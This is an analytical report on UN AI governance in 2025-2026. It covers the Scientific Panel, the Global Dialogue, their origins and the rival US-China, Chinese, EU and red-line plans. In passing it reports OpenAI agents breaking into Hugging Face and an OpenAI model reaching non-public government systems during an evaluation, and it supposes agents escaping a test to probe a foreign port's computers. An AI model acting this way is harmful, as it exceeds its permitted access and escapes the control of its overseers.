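Line-by-line approval by governments limits the IPCC's scientific independence more than anything else, but it is also the IPCC's greatest political strength. A government can weaken a sentence before approving it, but can hardly dismiss it afterward. The AI Panel's members don't need this approval, so they can write what they find, but any government is free to ignore them.

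This choice was deliberate but disputed. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating its experts, but rich countries refused any channel for government influence. States still kept a role in choosing the members. According to the South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40 from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions.

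The Panel could not have copied the IPCC's six-year timetable. An assessment that started when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would come out in late 2028. Working faster means less review, and Oweke notes that the thematic briefs get less scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel published its September brief as an "advance unedited version" and has promised to keep earlier versions online as it corrects the text, so readers can at least see what has changed.

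*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a middle way during the negotiations. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none of them currently working for a government or an AI company, would write the report and include every credible position. A council of 40 states would then review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take a two-thirds vote. A council member that disliked a sentence about its own companies would need 26 allies to remove it, whereas under the IPCC's consensus rule it could block the sentence alone. The footnotes would also show readers which governments objected, which neither the IPCC's approved summary nor the Panel's report does. This seems a better design than the one the UN adopted, although governments might have added too many footnotes.

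### Where assessment becomes advice

The General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The co-chairs have explained that recommendations could politicise the Panel's work, according to Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. The *Preliminary Report* accordingly has no list of recommendations, but several of its sentences come close:

- "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems."
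- "The most urgent governance shift required is from content moderation to system architecture."
- AI agents are "a step change that demands action".
- A UN-based platform is "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, governments and scientists.

A scientist can say that a bridge will collapse under heavy lorries without telling the mayor to close it. The statement about legal incentives goes further, because it favours law over other ways of changing companies' behaviour. The statement about the "most urgent" shift ranks policies, but the basis for the ranking is unclear, since the Panel admits there is little evidence on whether governance instruments work. The remark about a UN platform is mild, but it deserves slightly less weight because it comes from a UN body whose secretariat is coordinated by a UN office.

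In a September brief, the Panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider. A second brief, in November, covered capacity-building. According to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from the UN's innovation network (UNIN), the Panel finds that countries can build AI capacity in more than one way and need not develop frontier models. The brief describes national training programmes, shared computing and local language resources, and leaves governments to choose among them. It also suggests that countries can check how well a model works in their own languages by using test questions written with native speakers.

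Capacity-building was not among the subjects the Panel named for briefs in July, but governments had ranked it first in the consultation before the Dialogue. The Panel's members may have chosen it for that reason or because the evidence was ready. They have said they are ready to take on tasks from member states, so a short explanation of each choice would help readers judge how independent the agenda is.

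Much of the advice that people attribute to the Panel comes from others. The headline of a UN News story, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (Global Issues, 2026), attributes to the Panel a demand that the September brief does not make. The press release encouraged this reading by quoting a Panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". In July, The Next Web (2026) had reported that the Panel "calls for" independent evaluation and common standards. The full title of UNRIC's *AI explained*, a UN guide, continues "Why the world needs to act now".

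Officials also overstate what the Panel has done. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates its secretariat, said on the United Nations launch page that its findings were "independently verified". The members assessed other people's research but did not repeat the experiments.

### What ITU and OHCHR have reason to stress

UN bodies compete for mandates and shrinking donor funding. Oweke saw some of them lobby governments for positions that would strengthen their own role and weaken another body's. Each body therefore has a reason to describe AI's problems as ones it can solve.

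ITU holds meetings, sets technical standards and works on connectivity, so it tends to conclude that the world needs more participation, standards and infrastructure. These conclusions may be right, but ITU also needs the largest technology companies to keep coming to its meetings, and bluntly blaming one of them would make that harder. Its 2025 report is more convincing where it goes against ITU's interest, as in the white paper's statement that few firms adopt formal standards.

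OHCHR has good reason to look for human rights violations, and little reason to dwell on how rare a harm is or how many people a system helps. It also has an interest in governments treating new dangers as human rights questions, because that keeps it in the discussion. Türk's turn to existential risk in September fits that interest. But it also exposed him to the charge of repeating the industry's warnings, and a purely self-interested official might have avoided that criticism.

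Agreement among these bodies is weaker confirmation than it looks, because their staff and sources overlap. Seven of the nine rapporteurs who supported the Panel came from ITU, OHCHR and UNESCO. The UN's advisory body, UNCTAD and the Panel have all published that 118 countries are missing from discussions of AI governance, but the figure appears to come from a single count.

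## How the assessments led to new UN bodies

The figure of 118 absent countries comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), in which the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI used it to argue for new institutions. The report's first two recommendations were an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. Both now exist, but establishing how much the report contributed to their creation takes some care.

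António Guterres convened the advisory body in October 2023 for a year. Its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They consulted more than 500 experts in 18 sessions on specific subjects. Like the later Panel, they published a consensus that no member had to endorse in full.

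### The case for global governance

The members argued that AI crosses borders at every stage. Its minerals and training data come from many countries, and people everywhere use the same general-purpose models, so a developer's bad decision can hurt people far away. Nobody understands the models well enough to control them fully, and those who release them seldom answer for the consequences. The members feared that governments acting separately could end up in a "race to the bottom" on safety and rights.

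This reasoning is strongest for harms that one country can't stop by itself, such as an attack by an AI agent running on servers abroad. It is weaker for harms such as a welfare office wrongly denying families benefits because of a model's errors, since the country's own courts and legislators could deal with those. The advisory body accepted that much of the work would be national or regional.

*Governing AI for Humanity* found that existing efforts to govern AI left out whole regions, were poorly coordinated and seldom produced results. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in its Western group.

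The choice of initiatives partly explains this result. The seven initiatives included ones from the G7, the G20, the OECD and the Council of Europe, which most developing countries can't simply join. The count left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, which those countries had a say in. It fairly measures who was writing rules outside the UN, but leaving out the UN's own work was almost bound to make a UN forum look like the remedy.

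The members' case for a panel and a dialogue owed more to exclusion and poor coordination than to fear of AI itself, including fear of losing control of it. They listed bias, surveillance, disinformation, energy use and autonomous weapons among the risks. They had met people who feared extinction and people who expected boundless benefits, did not know which future was more likely, and chose to concentrate on the near term.

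### Seven recommendations and their fate

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology in general, on 22 September 2024. Eleven months later the UN General Assembly settled the details of the Panel and the Dialogue in resolution 79/325. The table shows what became of each of the advisory body's recommendations in both texts.

| Recommendation | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 | Result |
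|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Agreement to create it | Creation, with 40 members | Taken up |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Agreement to start it | One meeting a year, of up to two days | Taken up in a weaker form |
| Standards exchange | Appeal to standards bodies to cooperate | Compatible approaches to governance as a topic for the Dialogue | Dropped as a body |
| Capacity development network | Promise to use existing UN mechanisms | The same idea, as a topic for the Dialogue | Weakened |
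| Global fund for AI | Request to the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Nothing on a fund | Weakened, then absent |
| Global AI data framework | Working group on data governance in general | Open data as a topic for the Dialogue | Weakened |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Request for a proposal for an office on all digital technology | Staff support "within existing resources and mandates" | Weakened |

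Governments accepted the two proposals that cost least and created no binding obligations. The Panel is close to what the advisory body wanted, but the advisory body had also wanted quarterly digests on AI's uses for development and special reports on new risks. The Assembly instead let the Panel decide which briefs were necessary. These looser terms let the Panel make the OpenAI incident the subject of its first brief in September 2026.

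Governments cut more from the proposal for the Dialogue. The advisory body had suggested two meetings a year, one mainly on opportunities and the other mainly on risks. It also wanted states to voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Governments settled on a single meeting covering both subjects and left incidents off the list of topics. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month as the first Dialogue, so states would soon have had an obvious incident to discuss.

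The capacity network would have linked centres that lent out trainers, computing power and data. The nearest equivalent is the UN AI Resource Hub, an online catalogue to which UN agencies added a page on training and fellowships during the Dialogue. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of that session, a UNESCO official counts 623 capacity-building initiatives by 66 UN entities. Only 87 of the initiatives involve more than one entity. The catalogue helps ministries find courses, but it does not provide computing power.

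The global AI fund that Guterres has promoted began as the advisory body's fifth recommendation. The body wanted governments and companies to pay for shared computers, testing tools and data sets to "put a floor under the AI divide". It did not promise that the fund would give anyone access to the most advanced computing. In the Compact, governments asked for financing options that took this proposal into account, but they did not agree to pay for it.

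The advisory body also wanted one small office to coordinate the new institutions. ODET, the UN's digital technology office, does part of this job, but it runs the Dialogue jointly with ITU, UNESCO and the Secretary-General's office (United Nations, 2026).

The seven recommendations do not include monitoring, verification, enforcement or emergency response. The members thought AI might one day require institutions with such powers, as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had. They wrote that this need could arise if the risks became "more acute", but they did not define a threshold.

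### Influence or coincidence

The UN General Assembly opens the resolution by recalling that governments had decided in the Compact to create both bodies.

The advisory body's influence on the Compact is harder to establish. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), an entry in a policy database, states that the recommendations "provided inspiration" for governments. But *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) dates the final report's release to 19 September 2024, only three days before governments adopted the Compact. Diplomats had been negotiating for months by then, so they can't have started from that report, though they may have drawn on the interim report of December 2023 or talked to the body's members.

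The evidence that the report influenced governments is most direct for the fund, because they cited the advisory body's recommendation in the Compact. The report had been public for only three days by then, so the negotiators must have known about the proposal in advance. For the Panel and the Dialogue, the evidence is mostly that the report and the resolution describe similar arrangements. In both, experts serve in a personal capacity and publish once a year, and the policy forum meets "in the margins" or "on the margins" of other UN events. Such phrases are common at the UN, so they don't prove that anyone copied them from the report.

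Other assessments had even less visible effect on the resolution. The Assembly did not cite the Safety Report, OHCHR's taxonomy or UNCTAD's study. It cited its own earlier resolutions and took some of the wording from them. The first topic it set for the Dialogue, "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, repeats part of the title of a March 2024 resolution, and capacity-building was the subject of another that July.

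Governments agreed to create the Panel four months before the first full Safety Report came out, so it is hard to see the Panel as the report's successor, even though Bengio leads both. The advisory body had named other models for the Panel, including the IPCC and the UN committee that studies the effects of atomic radiation.

The assessments may still have had an effect, since diplomats read reports that they don't cite, and UN resolutions rarely refer to outside research. But nobody can show from the text that a particular finding about AI's dangers produced the Panel. The Assembly gave sustainable development and closing digital divides as the purposes of the Dialogue, which are closer to UNCTAD's concerns than to Bengio's.

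### How the Panel's members were chosen

The UN General Assembly left most of the choice of members to the Secretary-General. He had to publish criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people, one for each seat, for the Assembly to appoint. Governments could nominate candidates, and he had to give their nominations "due consideration", but no government was entitled to fill a seat.

The selection criteria were expertise in AI or a related field, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women. UN employees were not eligible. Members serve for three years.

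No more than two members of the Panel may share a nationality or an affiliation. The nationality cap matters most for the United States and China, which produce most of the leading models. Together, their citizens can hold at most four of the 40 seats. This protects other countries' share of the Panel but limits how many people it can take from the two countries with the most leading models.

The cap on affiliation is a weaker safeguard because it applies to each employer separately. No company can fill more than two seats, but several companies in the same industry can take two each. The rules therefore allow the four members whose main job, by Oweke's count, is at a large American technology company.

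### What the two bodies may and may not do

The Panel's task is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". Its members can set up working groups, consult outside experts informally and brief the Assembly up to twice a year. They cannot demand documents from a company, inspect a data centre or order a test of a model. If a developer has not published a result, members can only ask for it. The Panel's reliance on developers' figures, which its critics dislike, therefore comes partly from its mandate.

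The Assembly did not give either body a budget. UN offices have to support them from existing resources, and the rest comes from voluntary contributions by governments, companies, foundations and others. Under the resolution, these contributions should be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The Panel has named its donors but has not published the amounts. The more natural reading of the resolution is that the amounts should be public too, though the Panel could argue that a list of names is enough.

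At the Dialogue, governments can compare laws, describe what has gone wrong and look for common ground, but the meeting has no power to adopt rules or settle disputes. Its formal product is a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The second pair of co-chairs must also consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, though these would only feed into later talks.

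Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue may deal with military AI, and this limit became stricter during the negotiations. In a UN General Assembly draft from June 2025, "non-military" described only the Compact. The next draft applied the limit to the resolution itself, which left some doubt about what the Panel's members could study later. By 17 July, the limit also covered "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and governments kept that wording.

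Autonomous weapons were among the risks that led the advisory body to call for new institutions, but they are outside the remit of both new bodies. The General Assembly discusses military AI separately, in its disarmament committee.

### The first Dialogue, July 2026

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, counted more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. More than 1,000 companies, universities, civil society groups and other organisations also took part. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. Some sources may have counted people who registered but did not come, or who attended one of the other events in Geneva that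 week.

Only 75 of the UN's 193 members had joined any of the advisory body's seven initiatives. The Dialogue in Geneva brought in many of the other 118, even by the lower count of 163 delegations. If every delegation represented a UN member, at least 88 of those 118 countries attended, even if all 75 others came.

According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the plenary sessions for government statements lasted three and a half hours in total, which would have given each delegation about 77 seconds if all had spoken.

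The seven topics in the resolution became four themes:

- **Opportunities and implications:** AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects.
- **AI divides:** capacity-building, access, and open software, data and models.
- **Safe, secure and trustworthy AI:** this included making different countries' approaches compatible.
- **Human rights:** transparency, accountability and human oversight.

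According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, a government and a representative of another group were to co-chair a session on each theme. The way the organisers grouped topics affected the discussion. They put open models under AI divides, treating them mainly as a way to spread the technology. In a session on safety, people might have asked first how anyone could recall a dangerous model after its release.

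The sessions on safety and on human rights took place at the same time on the second morning, so no one could attend both, and a country that had sent one official had to choose between them. Two months later, Türk argued that the two subjects belong together.

The Panel presented its *Preliminary Report* in a one-hour session on the first day, after delegations had had five days to read it. The Assembly had required a presentation but had not asked governments to respond to the findings, and they had no negotiated text in which to accept or reject them. The advisory body had hoped for a relationship like that between the IPCC and the UN climate conferences, where governments negotiate decisions using the science. In Geneva the report informed the discussion, and IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings, found that participants stressed cooperation based on science. Those comments support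 the idea of a panel but don't show that any government changed its position because of this one's findings.

### What the co-chairs recorded

In the notice from UN ODET, the four areas of "emerging convergence" are these:

1. AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
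3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, must be considered throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to meet because every country belongs to it.

Much of this appeared in UN documents before the meeting. The co-chairs' list of "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical" implications matches the one in the resolution, in the same order. The fourth point closely resembles a line about AI's opportunities and risks in the UN's own announcement of 15 June: "No country can address either alone." Delegates may well agree with both statements, but the statements probably reveal little about what was discussed over the two days.

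The Panel's influence is most likely in the reference to children. The Assembly had not mentioned them in the resolution, and the Panel had put abuse imagery first in its account of risks. But the reference could also have come from the G7 leaders, who had called for child protection measures in June, or from Guterres, who proposed his pledge at the Dialogue itself. The contrast between access and capacity also appears in the Panel's report, but the advisory body had already written in 2024 that more computing power might not always be the answer.

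The four areas do not include red lines, although Guterres had named them as a priority, along with safety, capacity and transparency. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says that civil society groups wanted the co-chairs to include bans on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats. A ban on lethal uses would have been difficult to include, since most of them are military and so outside the Dialogue's remit. The other bans were within the remit, but they were unlikely to appear in a list of points on which governments were converging.

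### The Assembly's vote in November 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. But fifteen months later, its Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, was divided over a Russian draft on AI governance. The committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, gives 42 abstentions, but 47 is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 states, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms.

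Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Its 13 paragraphs affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development and address support for the Panel and the Dialogue. They also state that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The Assembly had adopted almost the same sentence by consensus in March 2024, so the 57 states that voted against the draft were probably not objecting to that sentence.

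The reported objections were mostly about process. The EU thought the draft would influence a separate UN review before the real discussion had begun, and the United States thought it favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its concerns mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. According to the reports, none of these states objected to the existence of either body.

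Zambia said it abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly had only encouraged donors to pay for their travel. Some of the previously absent countries that the forum was meant to include could therefore miss it because they can't afford the trip to New York.

The committee's draft becomes a resolution only if the full Assembly adopts it. The Assembly was due to consider it in December, but no vote appears to have taken place by 5 December. If states vote as they did in committee, the draft will pass, because abstentions don't count. The resolution would not be legally binding.

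### The second Dialogue and the review

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October 2026 the president of the Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. The Panel's next annual report will inform the meeting. If the Panel publishes it weeks in advance this time, governments could prepare responses to particular findings, and readers could check whether the report had influenced the governments' common understandings.

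Those understandings will go to the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Governments may then decide whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Panel's first members serve until early 2029. The resolution does not specify what happens to either body if the Assembly reaches no decision.

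## The dispute over who should coordinate, and how firmly

The Dialogue's co-chairs recorded broad agreement that no government can govern AI alone, but governments draw very different conclusions from this. The disagreement was already public in February 2026, when the UN General Assembly voted on the 40 people Guterres had proposed for the Panel. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and America's European allies were among the 117 states that voted in favour. The other 72 members did not vote.

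The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to leave alone technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

This objection is wrong as a description of the Panel, whose members can only summarise research. The United States had also let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote less than six months earlier. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow the Panel, since governments adopted a climate treaty four years after the IPCC began work. Lovelace's list also includes human rights, which is Türk's basis for claiming a role in governing AI.

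By December 2026 governments and UN officials were promoting five different plans.

| Plan | Main backers | How countries would coordinate | Legal force so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding limits | Türk, some scientists and campaigners | Red lines, with independent verification | None |
| A forum for every state | Guterres, many developing countries | The Dialogue, with evidence from the Panel | None |
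| National leadership | United States | Direct deals with companies, allies and China | Mostly voluntary |
| A development organisation | China | A new body in Shanghai | A treaty that members are starting to approve |
| Common rules among advanced economies | EU, other G7 members | Laws and standards that fit together | Binding in the EU, voluntary in the G7 |

### Türk: binding limits

In September, Türk called for red lines and independent verification. The best argument for them is that a limit on every developer removes the commercial disadvantage of caution, and outside checks give each company some assurance that its rivals are complying. He also wants the countries in AI's supply chain to take part, which is sensible because they could refuse to sell chips and machines to anyone who broke the rules.

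The idea predates his speech. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including 10 Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026 and to set up an independent body to enforce them, as The Next Web recalls. With less than four weeks left, no such agreement is in sight, although the incidents of 2026 have strengthened the case for one. Even at the Human Rights Council, countries brought proposals that rival Türk's to the same session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

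### Guterres: a forum for every state

Supporters of the Dialogue believe countries are more likely to follow rules they helped write. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres told a conference in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Panel's reports give a ministry with no AI specialists the same evidence as one with hundreds.

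Even some critics think the process was unusually open. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. The organisers also asked participants how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing meetings, rather than taking its usefulness for granted. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion that followed in July, in which more than one AI policy specialist saw the Geneva meeting as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance.

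### The United States: national leadership and direct deals

The United States argues that the country with the leading developers can act fastest, and that a slow international process would mostly help its rivals. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up.

The US government already has better access to frontier models than any UN body can get. Its testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of these agreements explicitly provide for evaluations before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before they release it.

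The strongest part of the case is arithmetic. American and Chinese institutions together produced 88% of the notable AI models of 2025. If the gravest dangers come from the most capable models, a deal between two governments could cover most of them, and a treaty among the other 191 UN members would cover very few. The two governments have taken several steps towards such a deal:

- **May, Beijing.** The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also quotes him as saying that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.
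- **September, Washington.** Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought these steps important.
- **10 November, New York.** Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).
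- **19 November, Shenzhen.** Trump said that he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).
- **20 November.** Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

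The US and Chinese governments use different names for their talks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version uses "AI Dialogue". According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. An "SI incident" therefore need not involve a machine smarter than people.

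The United States works with its allies mainly on supply chains. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure the supply of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany, Chile and Panama, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system that would speed trusted shipments of chips and minerals through customs, starting with a pilot in Panama. Pax Silica does little about dangerous models, but it gives other countries a practical reason to work with Washington.

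### China: an organisation for development

China's plan appeals to governments that put capacity first, as most did in the consultation before the Dialogue. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that in November China became the first country to ratify the agreement. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

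A treaty organisation, unlike a two-day meeting, can employ staff and run projects all year. China can also offer the organisation's members the capable open-weight models that Chinese companies release. Specialists convened by Tanner and colleagues thought these releases had done more for other countries' capacity than China's diplomatic promises had.

They were less impressed by WAICO itself. They noted that it had no Western members, few African ones and no clear commitments, and called it more of an "optics exercise". Its growth to 38 members weakens the criticism of its membership a little. The lack of commitments is more serious, though it is early to expect results because WAICO is not yet fully operational.

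### The EU and the G7: common rules for large markets

The EU's advantage is that it already has a law. A company that sells AI to some 450 million Europeans has to follow the AI Act wherever it is based, and may find it cheaper to build one compliant product for the whole world than several versions. If the other advanced economies adopted compatible rules, few companies could ignore them.

At their summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the G7 leaders called for a common framework for child safety in place of separate national rules. They also discussed how to share information about incidents. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others joined them for a working lunch, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented.

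Outside child safety, the G7 has been less ambitious. Under its Hiroshima AI Process, companies voluntarily report how they manage AI risks. Ministers updated the reporting framework in May, but the leaders did not mention it in their texts a month later. The EU has also slowed down. Its transparency rules took effect on 2 August, but it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Companies that expect more delays have less reason to prepare.

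### Would the frontier developers take part?

Türk's plan is weakest on enforcement. The Human Rights Council cannot bind states, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance. Türk's office intends to deal with the companies directly, which may get him meetings and perhaps some information, but companies that talk to him voluntarily can stop at any time.

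Aneja and Gupta count the absence of the United States as a serious weakness of the Dialogue. An adviser from the White House science office did speak in Geneva, but that commits the US government to very little. China voted for the Panel's members and welcomes UN talks, yet it has put much of its effort into its own organisation, WAICO. Chinese developers would probably cooperate with WAICO if Beijing wanted them to, but neither the United States nor its companies have a reason to join.

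The EU can require American companies to follow its rules if they sell in Europe, but those companies can release a product there late or not at all. The G7 includes the United States but not China.

The direct talks work best because they bring together the two governments that matter most. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, and Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that Beijing takes the talks seriously. But the talks are fragile, because either leader could end them over issues that have little to do with AI safety, such as chips, rare earths or Taiwan. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

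### Could anyone check compliance?

The EU's bans are the easiest commitments to check. For example, an inspector can find out whether a school uses software to read its pupils' emotions. The maximum fine for using such software there is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web.

Türk's limits would be much harder to check because they concern what a model can do. Inspectors would face all the testing problems the Panel describes, starting with access to the model.

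Under the American system, developers choose whether to give the government early access to their models. The June order does not specify what officials should do with the 30 days beyond deciding whether a model counts as a frontier model. It gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, and an advisory role to CAISI's parent agency. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether early access will be connected to CAISI's testing.

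The United States and China have not publicly explained the basics of their incident channel: who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test and began probing the computers of a Chinese port. A quick message from Washington saying that nobody had ordered this could prevent retaliation. But Chinese officials would have no way to confirm the message, and American officials might be reluctant to admit such a failure to a rival. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

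The military understanding is even harder to verify. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A missile looks the same whether or not an officer approved the launch. The understanding may still be useful if it leads each military to write the rule into its own procedures, but each side would have to trust that the other had done so.

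WAICO has published aims but nothing that an inspector could measure, and the Dialogue has produced no commitments to check.

### Would countries without frontier models gain a voice?

The Dialogue has the broadest participation. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports the co-chairs' first count of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, which is lower than the count they published in September. Even the first count includes far more countries than the 38 in WAICO or the 24 signatories of Pax Silica. The G7 invited India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt to Évian, but as guests.

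Direct talks between Washington and Beijing do worst at warning other countries. In June 2026, during a training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The channel, as the two governments have described it, would carry warnings between them, so Australia would have received none through it. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, quoted by Sedensky, thinks other countries may copy the idea. If several did, Australia might get its warning through a channel of its own.

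Pax Silica offers its members contracts and a place in the supply chain, but little influence over the models. Many signatories want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, because the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. WAICO's members will have a formal say in how it works, but the value of that say will depend on its budget and voting rules, and on whether small members can outvote the host.

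Some specialists convened by Tanner and colleagues feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would split the world into two camps. Countries' behaviour so far gives some reason to doubt this. Kazakhstan has joined both. Brazil was a guest of the G7 in June and a founder of WAICO in July. El Salvador joined Pax Silica about ten days before its ambassador co-chaired the UN Dialogue. Smaller countries seem to be taking what each plan offers, which is a reasonable strategy while none of the plans requires them to choose.

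### Is the Dialogue too abstract to be useful?

None of the five plans does well on all three of participation, checking and voice. This is the best argument for a UN body that connects the others. One speaker at the July discussion said the UN's most plausible role was like that of an orchestra's conductor, coordinating the work of existing institutions rather than writing new frameworks.

Others at the discussion complained that the talks in Geneva had stayed abstract. Aneja and Gupta go further, arguing that researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, so another forum for discussing them adds little, and that the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into enforceable commitments. They also found that participants seldom identified who was responsible for a harm, and that many assumed more access to AI was a good thing. They point out that the talks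 largely left out AI in warfare and domestic surveillance. The mandate excludes military AI, which explains the first gap but not the second.

They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms with plenty of evidence, and to set mandatory disclosure rules and enforceable red lines for those harms. The Dialogue can't do this under its present mandate, and governments that gave it so little power in 2025 are unlikely to give it much more. Some of the other proposals need no new powers, including giving regulators practical tools such as procurement standards and methods for reporting incidents, and holding regular regional meetings to help set the Dialogue's agenda.

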